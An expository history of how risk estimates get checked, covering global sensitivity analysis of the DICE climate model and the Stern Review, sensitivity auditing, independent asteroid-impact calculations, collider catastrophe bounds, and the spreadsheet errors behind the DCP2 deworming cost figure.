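Risk estimates often multiply several factors together. The corrected utensil intake multiplies three, and with the spreads assumed earlier for the Monte Carlo simulation, each factor has a first-order index of 0.19 and a total index of 0.51. Interactions account for 44% of the variance. But if the analyst studies the logarithm of the intake, the product becomes a sum, the interactions vanish and each factor accounts for exactly a third of the variance. Because the indices depend on the scale, whoever publishes them has to state which scale was used.

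### What the indices cost and assume

The modeller has to choose a probability distribution for every input, and a wider distribution makes an input look more important. The indices also assume that the inputs vary independently. When inputs are correlated, Anderson and colleagues explain, the variance can't be divided neatly among them. Variance is also a poor summary of uncertainty when the distribution of the result is lopsided or has several peaks, as risk estimates often do. They add a measure called delta, which is half the average area between the result's distributions before and after one input is fixed. Delta stays the same if the analyst switches to logarithms.

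Estimating all the first-order and total indices with an efficient design takes N(n + 2) runs, where n is the number of inputs and N is the size of the random sample. For 51 inputs and a sample of 1,000, that is 53,000 runs, against 103 for a one-at-a-time table. On one machine, that takes about 15 hours if each run takes a second, and about six years if each takes an hour. Modellers need fewer runs if they first screen out inputs that hardly matter, as analysts of the British epidemic model CovidSim did. Newer methods estimate first-order indices and delta from an ordinary Monte Carlo sample, with no extra runs.

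In 1991 Max Morris published a screening method that takes little computation. It still moves one input at a time, but does so from many different starting points. It works on the product example as long as the analyst averages the sizes of the changes in the output and ignores their signs. Otherwise the rises and falls cancel.

None of these methods can rank an input that the modeller has left fixed. A reader of *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of AI progress, found one such input, an untested growth parameter.

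### A climate model tested both ways

Anderson and colleagues applied these methods to DICE, a model of the climate and the world economy by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. One of its outputs is the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more ton of emissions. Nordhaus had picked eight of the model's 51 inputs and moved them one at a time, in steps of one standard deviation. Three of them mattered most:

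| Standard deviations above the mean | Productivity growth | Climate sensitivity | Damage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $28.10 | $28.10 | $28.10 |
| 1 | $36.07 | $38.07 | $40.99 |
| 2 | $48.08 | $46.44 | $53.89 |
| 3 | $51.21 | $53.49 | $66.80 |

Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, ranks second when the inputs are moved one step, third at two steps and second again at three. A modeller deciding whether climate sensitivity or the input it trades places with deserved more research would get a different answer depending on how far the inputs were moved.

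A fourth input was the cost of a "backstop" technology, a clean energy source that could replace all fossil fuels. Moving it by as much as five standard deviations left the social cost of carbon at $28.10, so anyone reading the table would have dropped it. But when Anderson and colleagues varied the inputs together, the interaction between productivity growth and the cost of the backstop had the strongest effect of any interaction on the social cost of carbon. For emissions in 2105, the strongest interaction was between climate sensitivity and the damage coefficient, though neither had changed emissions by more than about 3% alone. Interactions between pairs of inputs accounted for about 42% of the variance in the social cost of carbon and 61% of the variance in emissions. These estimates come from a simplified stand-in for DICE, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain, but evidently an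 input that has no effect when varied alone can matter in combination with others in a model that people use, as it did in the toy example.

The paper also contains an error that readers can find by checking the arithmetic. Its reprint of Nordhaus's results lists the percentages for climate sensitivity beside the damage coefficient, apparently copied across by mistake. It gives the rise from $28.10 to $40.99 as 35%, but the correct figure is 46%.

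### The Stern Review

The best-known fight over a sensitivity analysis also concerned climate damages. In October 2006 Nicholas Stern, then head of the British government's economic service, published a review of the economics of climate change. It estimated the cost of doing nothing at between 5% and 20% of consumption per person, "now and forever", and the cost of strong action at about 1% of output. The first figure expressed the uneven losses expected over the next two centuries as an equally bad steady loss, and it depended heavily on how much weight the review gave to later losses.

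Economists usually compare present and future with a discount rate, which in the standard formula is δ + ηg. The rate of *pure time preference*, δ, is how much less people's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future. The growth rate of consumption is g, and η sets how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. Stern set δ at 0.1% a year, just enough to allow for the chance that nobody will be alive, and η at 1. Nordhaus, a leading critic, used 1.5% and 2. If consumption grows at 2% a year, $1,000 of damage in a century's time has these values today:

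| Pure time preference (δ) | η | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.1% | $125 |
| 1.5% | 1 | 3.5% | $32 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 4.1% | $18 |
| 1.5% | 2 | 5.5% | $5 |

A one-at-a-time table based on Stern's values would miss the fourth row, the one Nordhaus believed in. In the blog post *Sensitivity analysis*, the economist Quiggin (2006) identified pure time preference (δ) as the crucial parameter. In this table η matters more, but some economists have used a δ as high as 3%, which with η at 1 would lower the value to $8. The ranking of the inputs again depends on how much each one changes.

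Stern's team answered the critics with an added sensitivity analysis, in a document that Cambridge University Press later put online as Stern's *Technical Annex to Postscript* (2014). They reported that it slightly lowered the bottom of the damage range and raised the top, except at high rates of pure time preference, which they considered implausible on most ethical views. Nordhaus attacked the Review's assumptions in *Science* in 2007, and Stern and a colleague defended them in the same journal.

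Saltelli and the economist Béatrice d'Hombres were unconvinced by either side. Saltelli (2011) summarised the argument of their 2010 paper, *Sensitivity analysis didn't help*, in *Sensitivity auditing*, a set of slides for European Commission officials. The two had worked backwards from the published results to see which combinations Stern's team had run, and found gaps. Even the results they could see varied so much, they argued, that Stern should have admitted the answer depended heavily on the assumptions. They made the same criticism of Nordhaus, and thought both men were arguing over numbers that were "precisely wrong". A test run only after critics had attacked the estimate was also unlikely to persuade them.

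Stern's approach has a good defence. The Review's climate model, PAGE, already drew its scientific inputs at random, so the complaint about varying one input at a time applies mainly to the economic and ethical assumptions. Pure time preference is a moral judgement, not an unknown quantity like the melting point of a reactor component. Including it in a global analysis would mean putting a probability distribution on a moral view, and the resulting average would represent nobody's position. The table did show where the disagreement came from. Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who doubted Stern's choice of η, had concluded that the case for strong immediate action came more from the Review's views on fairness between generations than from new facts about the climate.

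How serious the criticism is depends on the claim being tested. The damage estimate of 5% to 20% was too narrow, because reasonable changes in the assumptions produced results well outside it. But the case for action required only that damages exceed the cost of preventing them, which can still be true across most of a wide range. A better design would have been a full global sensitivity analysis of the scientific inputs at each of several ethical positions, with the results printed side by side so that readers could choose the position.

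### Sensitivity auditing

Arguments like this persuaded Saltelli that better statistics would not be enough. He and colleagues proposed *sensitivity auditing*, a checklist that extends sensitivity analysis to a model's framing, omissions and use in argument. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) takes its title from an Italian novel in which a priest uses Latin to confuse a parishioner. The early warnings it cites include a 1988 complaint by the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane that IIASA fed the output of one unverified model into another.

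The seven rules below follow the wording of *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023). The examples come from that chapter, the 2012 paper and *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022).

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Check against a rhetorical use of mathematics | Global water models have dozens of inputs, but a straight line based on irrigated area alone closely matches their figures for irrigation. |
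| Adopt an "assumption hunting" attitude | Reviewers counted 35 assumptions behind a Dutch estimate of leukaemia near power lines. |
| Detect garbage in, garbage out (uncertainty shrunk or inflated to suit the argument) | The organisers of the PISA school tests publish a standard error for each country but not the effect of leaving some pupils out. |
| Find sensitive assumptions before they find you | Stern's team added their sensitivity analysis after critics had attacked the Review. |
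| Aim for transparency | Outsiders could not inspect a proprietary model of European policies on childhood obesity. |
| Do the right sums, not just the sums right | Modellers of a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, treated the rock as uniform when water could run through cracks. |
| Perform thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analyses | Most economic studies of diet and health vary one input at a time, though the inputs probably interact. |

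In the Dutch case, a ministry had asked the national health institute, RIVM, how many leukaemia cases power lines would cause if the statistical link between them were causal. RIVM estimated 0.4 to 0.5 extra childhood cases a year, out of about 110. Outside researchers audited the calculation by listing its assumptions, and a workshop that included RIVM's own experts completed the list and ranked it by likely influence on the answer. The participants then scored how well evidence supported each assumption. The most influential ones tended to have the weakest support, and the worst were in figures that RIVM had taken from epidemiology before it began its calculation. The assumption ranked first was that the link is causal, which no table of RIVM's inputs would have included because the ministry had asked RIVM to assume it.

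Even a faultless global sensitivity analysis would have given false comfort at Yucca Mountain, because it would have varied the inputs only within their assumed ranges. The modellers let water seepage vary up to 1 millimetre a year. Saltelli reports in *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) that traces of chlorine from nuclear bomb tests, found at the depth of the planned store, implied about 3,000 millimetres a year. He describes himself as "likewise guilty", having once calculated radiation doses 100,000 years ahead.

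The checklist has no pass mark. Two people who calculate a total index from the same model and distributions should get the same number, but two auditors can disagree about whether a model is transparent enough or its question too narrow, and the rules give them no way to settle it. Saltelli notes in his slides that the same criticisms can be used to defend an assessment or to discredit it. The Dutch workshop's scores for evidence come closest to a mark, but they are also judgements. The people who wrote the rules concede much of this. According to *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?*, not every rule applies to every model, and the 2012 paper calls the rules a minimum and offers "no guarantee that major blunders will be avoided".

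Sensitivity auditing also risks turning technical faults into accusations. Under the garbage-in rule, the auditor checks whether someone has shrunk or inflated the uncertainty on purpose, which an outsider can rarely know. PLOS's *whether environmental modellers are wrong*, a blog post replying to critics of environmental modelling, suggests that a partial analysis may only reflect a shortage of computing power, time or statistical skill. Sensitivity auditing seems most useful for drawing up questions for the modellers, and is much less convincing as a verdict, particularly when the auditor is a party to the dispute.

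### How common the bad tables are

Saltelli and Annoni found one-at-a-time tests in papers from *Science* and *Nature*, which suggested that even good journals didn't screen them out. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues carried out a broader survey in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017). They searched for recent journal articles on models, uncertainty and sensitivity analysis, took the twenty most cited in each of 19 fields, and kept 280 after discarding those without a proper analysis. Their text reports that 41% used global methods, 34% moved one input at a time, and 25% were unclear or had no sensitivity analysis. Their summary table gives 58% and 42% for the first two groups. These figures don't match the text even if the unclear papers are left out, which would give 55% and 45%.

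On either count, a large minority of influential papers used the weaker method. Saltelli and colleagues accept that method only for linear models, and no more than 8% of the models were clearly linear. Still, the word "false" in their title is stronger than this evidence supports. They classified methods and did not rerun the models, so nobody knows how many papers would have ranked the inputs differently or reached a different conclusion with a global analysis. Practice also varied by field, with global methods used in more than 70% of the papers in immunology and microbiology but only about 10% in pharmacology and toxicology.

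Modellers change one input at a time partly because they don't know enough statistics, but there are other reasons. It makes the cause of any change in the result clear, and it is less likely to crash the program than changing many inputs together. The risk of a crash is a reason to change many, since a global analysis usually turns up errors in the model, according to Saltelli and colleagues. Modellers also tend to trust their baseline. And varying many inputs can produce an embarrassingly wide range of results. The economist Edward Leamer thought researchers avoided such methods because "their honesty seems destructive". Official advice has not helped much. In 2003 the White House budget office described changing one variable at a time as the usual procedure, while the EPA's 2009 guidance preferred methods that let all the other inputs vary too.

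In medicine and economics, many researchers ran a full Monte Carlo simulation and then ranked the inputs with a chart that varied them one at a time. They could have ranked the inputs better by plotting the simulated results they already had against each input to see which ones the result followed most closely.

The most recent work applies the idea to language models. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) presents a method for testing properties such as bias or factual accuracy by changing a model's internal activity as well as its inputs. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to that activity to strengthen or weaken a particular concept. The auditor chooses tests to suit the model's intended use and scores each one on a graded scale, so a second team could try to reproduce the scores. That team would need access to the model's internals, which only the developer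 has for most leading commercial models.

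## 1998 to 2010: Independent calculations of asteroid and collider risk

Even a global sensitivity analysis tests only one team's model. A second team that builds its own model can find mistakes the first would not look for. Astronomers who calculate the risk of asteroid impacts have worked this way since 2002, a practice they adopted after an embarrassing false alarm. Physicists who had to show that a new particle collider would not destroy the Earth faced a harder problem because, unlike the astronomers, they could not settle the question by waiting for more observations.

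### Asteroid 1997 XF11

On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden, director of the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, announced that an asteroid one or two kilometres across would pass about 46,000 km from the Earth in October 2028. The center collects the world's measurements of asteroid positions for the International Astronomical Union (IAU). Marsden wrote that the asteroid, 1997 XF11, was "virtually certain" to come closer than the Moon and that a collision was "not entirely out of the question". In *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, Chapman (1999) says that astronomers read this and quickly calculated the odds of a collision as at least 1 in 1,000. They treated the uncertainty as a circle and compared the Earth's cross-section with the circle's area.

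Nobody else could check the full calculation because Marsden held new measurements back for a month. Chapman (1998) criticised this policy in *The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998*. Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, asked for the new measurements. While they waited, they calculated the impact probability from the older, public measurements and found that it was effectively zero. With the new measurements added, the probability was below 10⁻³⁰⁰, too small for their computer to represent.

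The two centres disagreed because the region of the asteroid's possible positions was far longer than it was wide. A small error in an asteroid's estimated orbital period puts its predicted position a little further ahead or behind on each circuit, so the error along its path keeps growing, while the error across the path does not. In *Could Asteroid 1997 XF11 Collide with Earth?*, Chodas and Yeomans (1998) described the region of possible positions in 2028 as an ellipse more than 1,000 times longer than it was wide. If such an ellipse were 2 million km long, it would be less than 2,000 km wide. The closest likely approach was about 28,000 km, so astronomers could be confident of a miss even though they could not yet predict the miss distance with any precision.

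JPL also made a mistake that evening when a plotting program drew the ellipse at right angles to its true direction. This confused Chodas and Yeomans but did not affect the probability. The next day a colleague found the asteroid on films from 1990, and the predicted miss distance grew to 980,000 km. Karri Muinonen of the University of Helsinki later showed that, based on measurements made by 22 December 1997, the chance of a 2028 impact was already below 10⁻⁴². Anyone with suitable software could have ruled out the impact two months before the announcement, without the old films that many journalists credited with ending the scare.

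Marsden (1999), in *1997 XF11*, conceded that a collision in 2028 would have required highly unusual circumstances, but argued that the close pass could have deflected the asteroid into an impact in 2037 or 2040. He divided the Earth's diameter by the circumference of its orbit, which gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, and then by the asteroid's shortest possible period, 1.53 years, to get odds of almost 1 in 100,000. (He mistakenly calls 1.53 the reciprocal of the period, but the result is right.) Chodas agreed with the figure, and those later impacts could not be ruled out without the 1990 films. But Marsden worked this out months afterwards, so it can't justify what he told the press in March.

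### Sentry and NEODyS

The IAU responded with a voluntary review, described in its *Position Statement* (2001). The IAU asked anyone predicting a serious impact to send the reviewers everything they needed to reproduce the calculation before making it public. Five specialists would normally reply within 72 hours. The review was confidential, although an earlier case had shown that checking a result quietly could arouse suspicion. In 1999 Andrea Milani of the University of Pisa calculated odds of about 1 in a billion that another asteroid would hit Earth, asked colleagues to check the paper, and then posted it on his website without publicity. The moderator of an internet forum found it there and alleged a cover-up.

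A second calculation proved a better check on impact predictions than a committee. Milani's group had an automatic system running in November 1999. *Whom should we call?* (Milani and Valsecchi, 2015) reports that since 2002, JPL's Sentry and Pisa's CLOMON2 have both scanned the next 90 to 100 years for possible impacts. CLOMON2's results are published on the NEODyS website.

Both start from the same public measurements, fit an orbit to them and estimate its uncertainty. They then replace the asteroid with many "virtual asteroids", each on a slightly different orbit that the measurements allow. They space these along the line of greatest uncertainty in the orbit, which for most asteroids means earlier or later along the path. Each program follows the virtual asteroids forward in time and, where neighbours pass near the Earth, searches between them for an orbit that hits. The impact probability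 is the share of the total uncertainty that such orbits occupy.

In a discussion printed with Engvold's *The IAU Role* (2007), Milani said that neither team posts an important case until the two results agree. A case is important if it rates above −2 on the logarithmic Palermo scale, which means that the asteroid is more than a hundredth as dangerous as all the undiscovered asteroids of its size or larger over the same period. The Pisa team also releases its software, and outsiders have run it and got the same results. Giovanni Valsecchi, one of the IAU's reviewers, said the second system had made the committee unnecessary. The cross-check can still be slow, as in December 2004, when the first measurements of the asteroid Apophis were so poor that the teams took three days to trust their own results.

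This permanent re-implementation has revealed differences as well as agreement. *Completeness of Impact Monitoring* (2018) compared the two lists from that April. Sentry's list had a surplus of possible impacts with probabilities near 1 in a billion, but Pisa's did not. JPL has since written a new version, Sentry-II, which uses a different method. In *A novel approach to asteroid impact monitoring and hazard assessment* (2021), Sentry-II's results closely match the old Sentry's down to 1 in 10 million. Below that, Sentry-II finds more possible impacts, with 1,214 asteroids on its list compared with the old Sentry's 1,134, and its results fit the Pisa group's analysis. The old method therefore probably caused the surplus, which affected only impacts too unlikely to matter in practice.

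The two systems are not fully independent, since a faulty measurement would cause errors in both. For most of their history they also searched along the same kind of line, as *Long-term impact risk for (101955) 1999 RQ36* (2009) notes, though with different code. A third system, described in *NEOForCE* (2025), used NASA's orbits and uncertainties for its comparison with Sentry-II, so the comparison tested only the later steps of the calculation.

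### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The arrangement was tested most publicly in 2025. On 27 January, the chance that 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, would hit the Earth in December 2032 passed 1%. Two days later, the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The probability rose above 3% and then fell to almost zero.

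A rise like this followed by a collapse is normal and doesn't mean that anyone miscalculated. Suppose, as a simplification, that the asteroid's possible positions form a line, all equally likely, and ignore the pull of the Earth's gravity. The Earth is about 12,700 km across, and the line gets shorter as measurements come in:

| Length of the line (km) | Is the Earth on it? | Chance of impact |
|---|---|---|
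| 1,270,000 | Yes | 1% |
| 635,000 | Yes | 2% |
| 410,000 | Yes | 3.1% |
| 200,000 | No | 0 |

As long as the Earth stays on the line, it takes up a growing share of the line's length. In the 2006 discussion printed with Engvold's paper, the astronomer David Morrison predicted that the hardest cases to explain to the public would be those in which the risk rose to a few per cent and then disappeared.

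Later calculations gave a 4.3% chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon instead. GameStar's *Kollision abgesagt* (2026) reported in August that this collision had also been ruled out, and Parolari (2026), in *Un asteroide de 60 metros volverá a acercarse en 2032*, wrote that new James Webb Space Telescope observations had settled the question. A week later, the news headline *Earth is in the clear* (2026) still described a Moon impact as possible, probably repeating the older odds.

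### Strangelets and the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The physicist Frank Wilczek remarked in print that the collider might produce *strangelets*, hypothetical specks of a new form of matter. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it could attract and convert ordinary nuclei until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but questions about safety spread through the media, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study.

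Wilczek and three colleagues, including Jaffe and Busza, wrote the safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They argued mainly from theory that each of four conditions necessary for a disaster was unlikely. They also used evidence from natural collisions. Cosmic rays had produced about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon's surface without destroying the Moon. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If the two kinds of collision were equivalent, the chance of disaster could hardly exceed 2 × 10¹¹ / 10²⁸, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

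They are not equivalent. Gold is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and a strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before it could do harm. The bound therefore depends on assumptions about particles nobody has seen. Another group, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, used exploding stars instead, reasoning that strangelets made in space would end up in stars and destroy them. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, collected both groups' bounds for a ten-year run and multiplied probabilities by the world population, then about 6 billion. The same multiplication for every bound gives:

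| Basis of the bound | Highest probability allowed | Expected deaths at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Moon, intermediate assumptions | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Stars, fast destruction of the Earth | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Stars, slow destruction of the Earth | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |

These are upper limits, and Kent stressed that the true risk could well be zero. He criticised what the physicists had said the limits proved. In their first version, Jaffe and colleagues said that their most cautious Moon bound, 1 in 10,000, left "a comfortable margin of error". A risk that high would mean 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent objected, they removed the reassurance and declined to say what risk was acceptable, but in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version.

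Dar and colleagues had written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their bound on the risk was 2 × 10⁻⁸ per ten-year run. That period contains 50 million such runs, and 50 million times 2 × 10⁻⁸ is 1, so their bound allowed a good chance of destroying the Earth in that time.

Kent later guessed at how Jaffe and colleagues had gone wrong. On their most cautious assumptions, if a catastrophe at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would then be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which looks reassuring. But if the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made only about one such strangelet. The Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹, or 37%, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size. To exclude a risk with 95% confidence, the expected number of strangelets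 has to be about three, which makes the bound three times weaker.

Kent based his acceptable level of risk on British rules for nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the chance of killing about five people below 1 in a million a year. For a global catastrophe that would kill 6 billion people, the same expected number of deaths gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting future generations would lower it to 10⁻²². He acknowledged that critics might find such limits impossibly strict, or want to weigh the benefits of the research. Some physicists preferred to compare the risk with that of a giant asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent's more modest argument is harder to answer. He argued that nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, so a bound of 120 expected deaths can't be enough reassurance by itself.

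Kent's paper also had an error, because he doubled the most cautious Moon bound when he copied it. He corrected the figure in 2015 after a reader, Eric Johnson, queried it.

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

By 2008 the worry had shifted to microscopic black holes that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN might create. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano wrote the main safety analysis. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) describe it as three arguments, each a fallback in case the one before it fails. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, they should keep an electric charge, in which case the Earth would already have stopped those made by cosmic rays, with no harm so far. If they were stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or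 would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Plaga (2008), in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, proposed a case he thought this analysis had missed. A black hole might at first radiate too weakly to evaporate, grow inside the Earth to about a kilogram, and then give off roughly 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, about a third of the power the Earth receives from the Sun.

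Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, recalculated the radiated power from the size of black hole that Plaga had assumed. They got about a ten-millionth of a watt, lower than Plaga's figure by a factor of 10²³. Plaga's model has an extra dimension of space, but he had used a relation between mass and size that holds only without one. His scenario also initially assumed that radiation was weaker than normal, but ended with radiation vastly stronger than normal for a black hole of that size.

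The error was in the form of the model. An arithmetic check would not have caught it, because 5 × 10¹⁶ watts does follow from Plaga's formula and inputs. Plaga kept the scenario in a later version and argued that nobody knows which formula applies at those sizes. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how suppressed radiation could exceed the normal amount. He also objected that the lightest black holes might behave unpredictably and pass through dense stars without stopping, which would make the survival of those stars weaker evidence of safety. The factor of 10²³ does not affect this separate objection.

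Giddings and Mangano never published a probability of disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano suggested in a talk at Oxford that the probability was below 10⁻⁴⁰.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A number like 10⁻⁴⁰ is the probability of disaster if the reasoning behind it is correct. Ord and colleagues, then all at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote this out with X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

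P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe given a sound argument. Suppose it is 1 in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. Then:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. For a reported risk of 10%, the same correction would make almost no difference.

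Ord and colleagues collected evidence from several fields on whether 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance that a risk calculation is flawed. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all papers got the scrutiny of those in top journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors. The strangelet analysis by Dar and colleagues had around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

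These rates suggest that 1 in 1,000 is optimistic for errors in general. But the formula uses the rate of errors that overturn the conclusion, and many errors don't. Ord and colleagues' best example from physics is a flaw that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. The flaw was to overlook that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, which makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a tiny risk, with a bound of 10⁻¹² a year, which is lower than the 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year from Dar and colleagues.

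The weakest part of the method is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Keeping the other two numbers from the example, the answer depends almost entirely on it:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues admit that people have "very little idea" what value to use for P(X|not A). For the LHC, they instead worked backwards from an acceptable level of risk. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, then P(X|not A) has to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be overly bold to assume this without further argument.

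That seems too pessimistic. Finding a flaw in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger, so P(X|not A) should be roughly the probability that a well-informed person would have given before reading the proof. For strangelets, that person would still know that a disaster requires four unlikely conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a 1 in 100 chance and they were independent. The chance of all four would be 1 in 100 million, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the Moon argument would add only 10⁻¹¹ to the risk. But the conditions may not be independent, which was also the problem with the pumps and valves in a reactor. All four judgements depend on the same theory of quarks, and Kent warned that the Moon and star bounds also depend partly on theory.

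Ord and colleagues also applied the method to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that readers should take the 1 in a billion at face value, the overall estimate would be about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

The formula also shows how much a second calculation can lower the estimated risk. On the evening of 11 March 1998, Yeomans told colleagues that the chance of an impact by 1997 XF11 was "zero", based on a program that had returned less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ and a plot that was the wrong way round. If there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that JPL had made a serious mistake, and the chance of an impact in that case was the 1 in 1,000 that Marsden's announcement implied, the risk was about 1 in a million. Muinonen's separate calculation, if it was equally reliable and unlikely to share JPL's mistakes, would have reduced that to 1 in a billion.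 In 1999, Chapman wrote that it was irresponsible for any researcher to insist on odds smaller than that.

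## 2011 to 2015: Spreadsheet errors in aid, banking and economics

Astronomers can calculate an impact risk twice because the measurements are public, but most published estimates are never recalculated. Many come from a single spreadsheet that few people besides its author have opened. Between 2011 and 2013, several such spreadsheets turned out to contain errors that had affected charitable giving, a bank's risk limits and the debate over public debt.

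### The $3.41 figure

Aid donors want to know what it costs to save a year of healthy life. This figure is the cost of a treatment divided by the harm it prevents, so an error in the estimate of harm makes the figure wrong too.

In 2006 the reference work *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2) put the cost of treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms at $3.41 per DALY. A DALY, or disability-adjusted life-year, is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The World Bank and the World Health Organization were among the organisations behind the book, and the chapter on worms had 18 authors. By this estimate, deworming ranked second in the book for cost-effectiveness, about 90 times better than treating drug-resistant tuberculosis.

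GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, had doubts about the figure before seeing the calculation. GiveWell's *Cost-effectiveness estimates* pointed out that DCP2 did not disclose the details, and that a well-known trial in Kenya had put a similar treatment at $280 per DALY. DCP2 also gave a price of $3.36 to $6.92 for treating schistosomiasis, another worm disease, and $8 to $19 for treating both together, yet it recommended the combination as extremely cost-effective. GiveWell guessed that someone had switched two of the figures. The actual error was a misplaced decimal point, and the price for schistosomiasis was $336 to $692. The correct range appeared elsewhere in the same book.

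GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* recounts that GiveWell had to correspond with six scholars for months to get the spreadsheet behind the $3.41 figure. The scholars first sent published papers, which a volunteer, Jonah Sinick, used to build his own estimate. He got a much higher cost, even though he used inputs that the chapter's authors had suggested. The scholars then sent the spreadsheet and a poorly labelled table of infection numbers, which they interpreted in conflicting ways. Finally, someone who had worked on the table supplied the unpublished paper it came from.

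Nearly all the benefit in the spreadsheet came from curing one symptom, cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. In Latin America, 45,060 out of 208,530 schoolchildren supposedly had it, or about 22%. The spreadsheet gave it a disability weight of 0.463, on a scale where 0 is full health, blindness is 0.6 and death is 1. For the region's 110 million children of that age, this implies a yearly loss of:

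0.22 × 110 million × 0.463 ≈ 11.2 million DALYs

The official figure for all the harm that roundworm did to those children was 31,000 DALYs. For the whole world it was 915,000. GiveWell went looking for the cause and found five errors:

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| Counting every child at risk of lasting impairment as impaired, when about 5% were | Overstated these cases 20 times |
| Applying numbers per million children to a group of 208,530 | Overstated every symptom about 5 times |
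| Using a weight of 0.463 for roundworm impairment instead of 0.024 | Overstated its severity 19 times |
| Swapping the weights of two whipworm symptoms | Overstated the harm from whipworm nearly 4 times, but understated it once the errors above were fixed |
| Assuming that a severe whipworm symptom lasts 0.05 years instead of one year | Understated its duration 20 times |

At least one of these errors came from a published source. The spreadsheet's builder had correctly copied the weight of 0.463 from the standard reference on the global burden of disease, which switched two roundworm symptoms in both editions. Colin Mathers, one of its authors, told GiveWell that his team had noticed and corrected the mistake in their own spreadsheets but had possibly left it in some published tables.

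The first three errors together inflated the main benefit by a factor of about 1,850. Correcting all five raised the cost by a factor of only 96, to $326.43 per DALY, because most of the remaining benefit then came from the other symptoms, which the errors had inflated less. The estimate's authors confirmed the major errors.

GiveWell thought the $326.43 estimate was too harsh on deworming, because it counted only one year of benefit from preventing lifelong harm. Including the later years lowered the estimate to $138.28. Sinick's separate estimate was $82.54, mainly because he assumed a lower cost per child. GiveWell's best guess for deworming programmes was $30 to $80, or roughly 9 to 23 times the published figure. Correcting the spreadsheet errors had raised that figure by a factor of about 100, but it was probably too low by a smaller factor. GiveWell's first email to the spreadsheet's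 author also missed one of the five errors and included a faulty attempt to allow for long-term effects.

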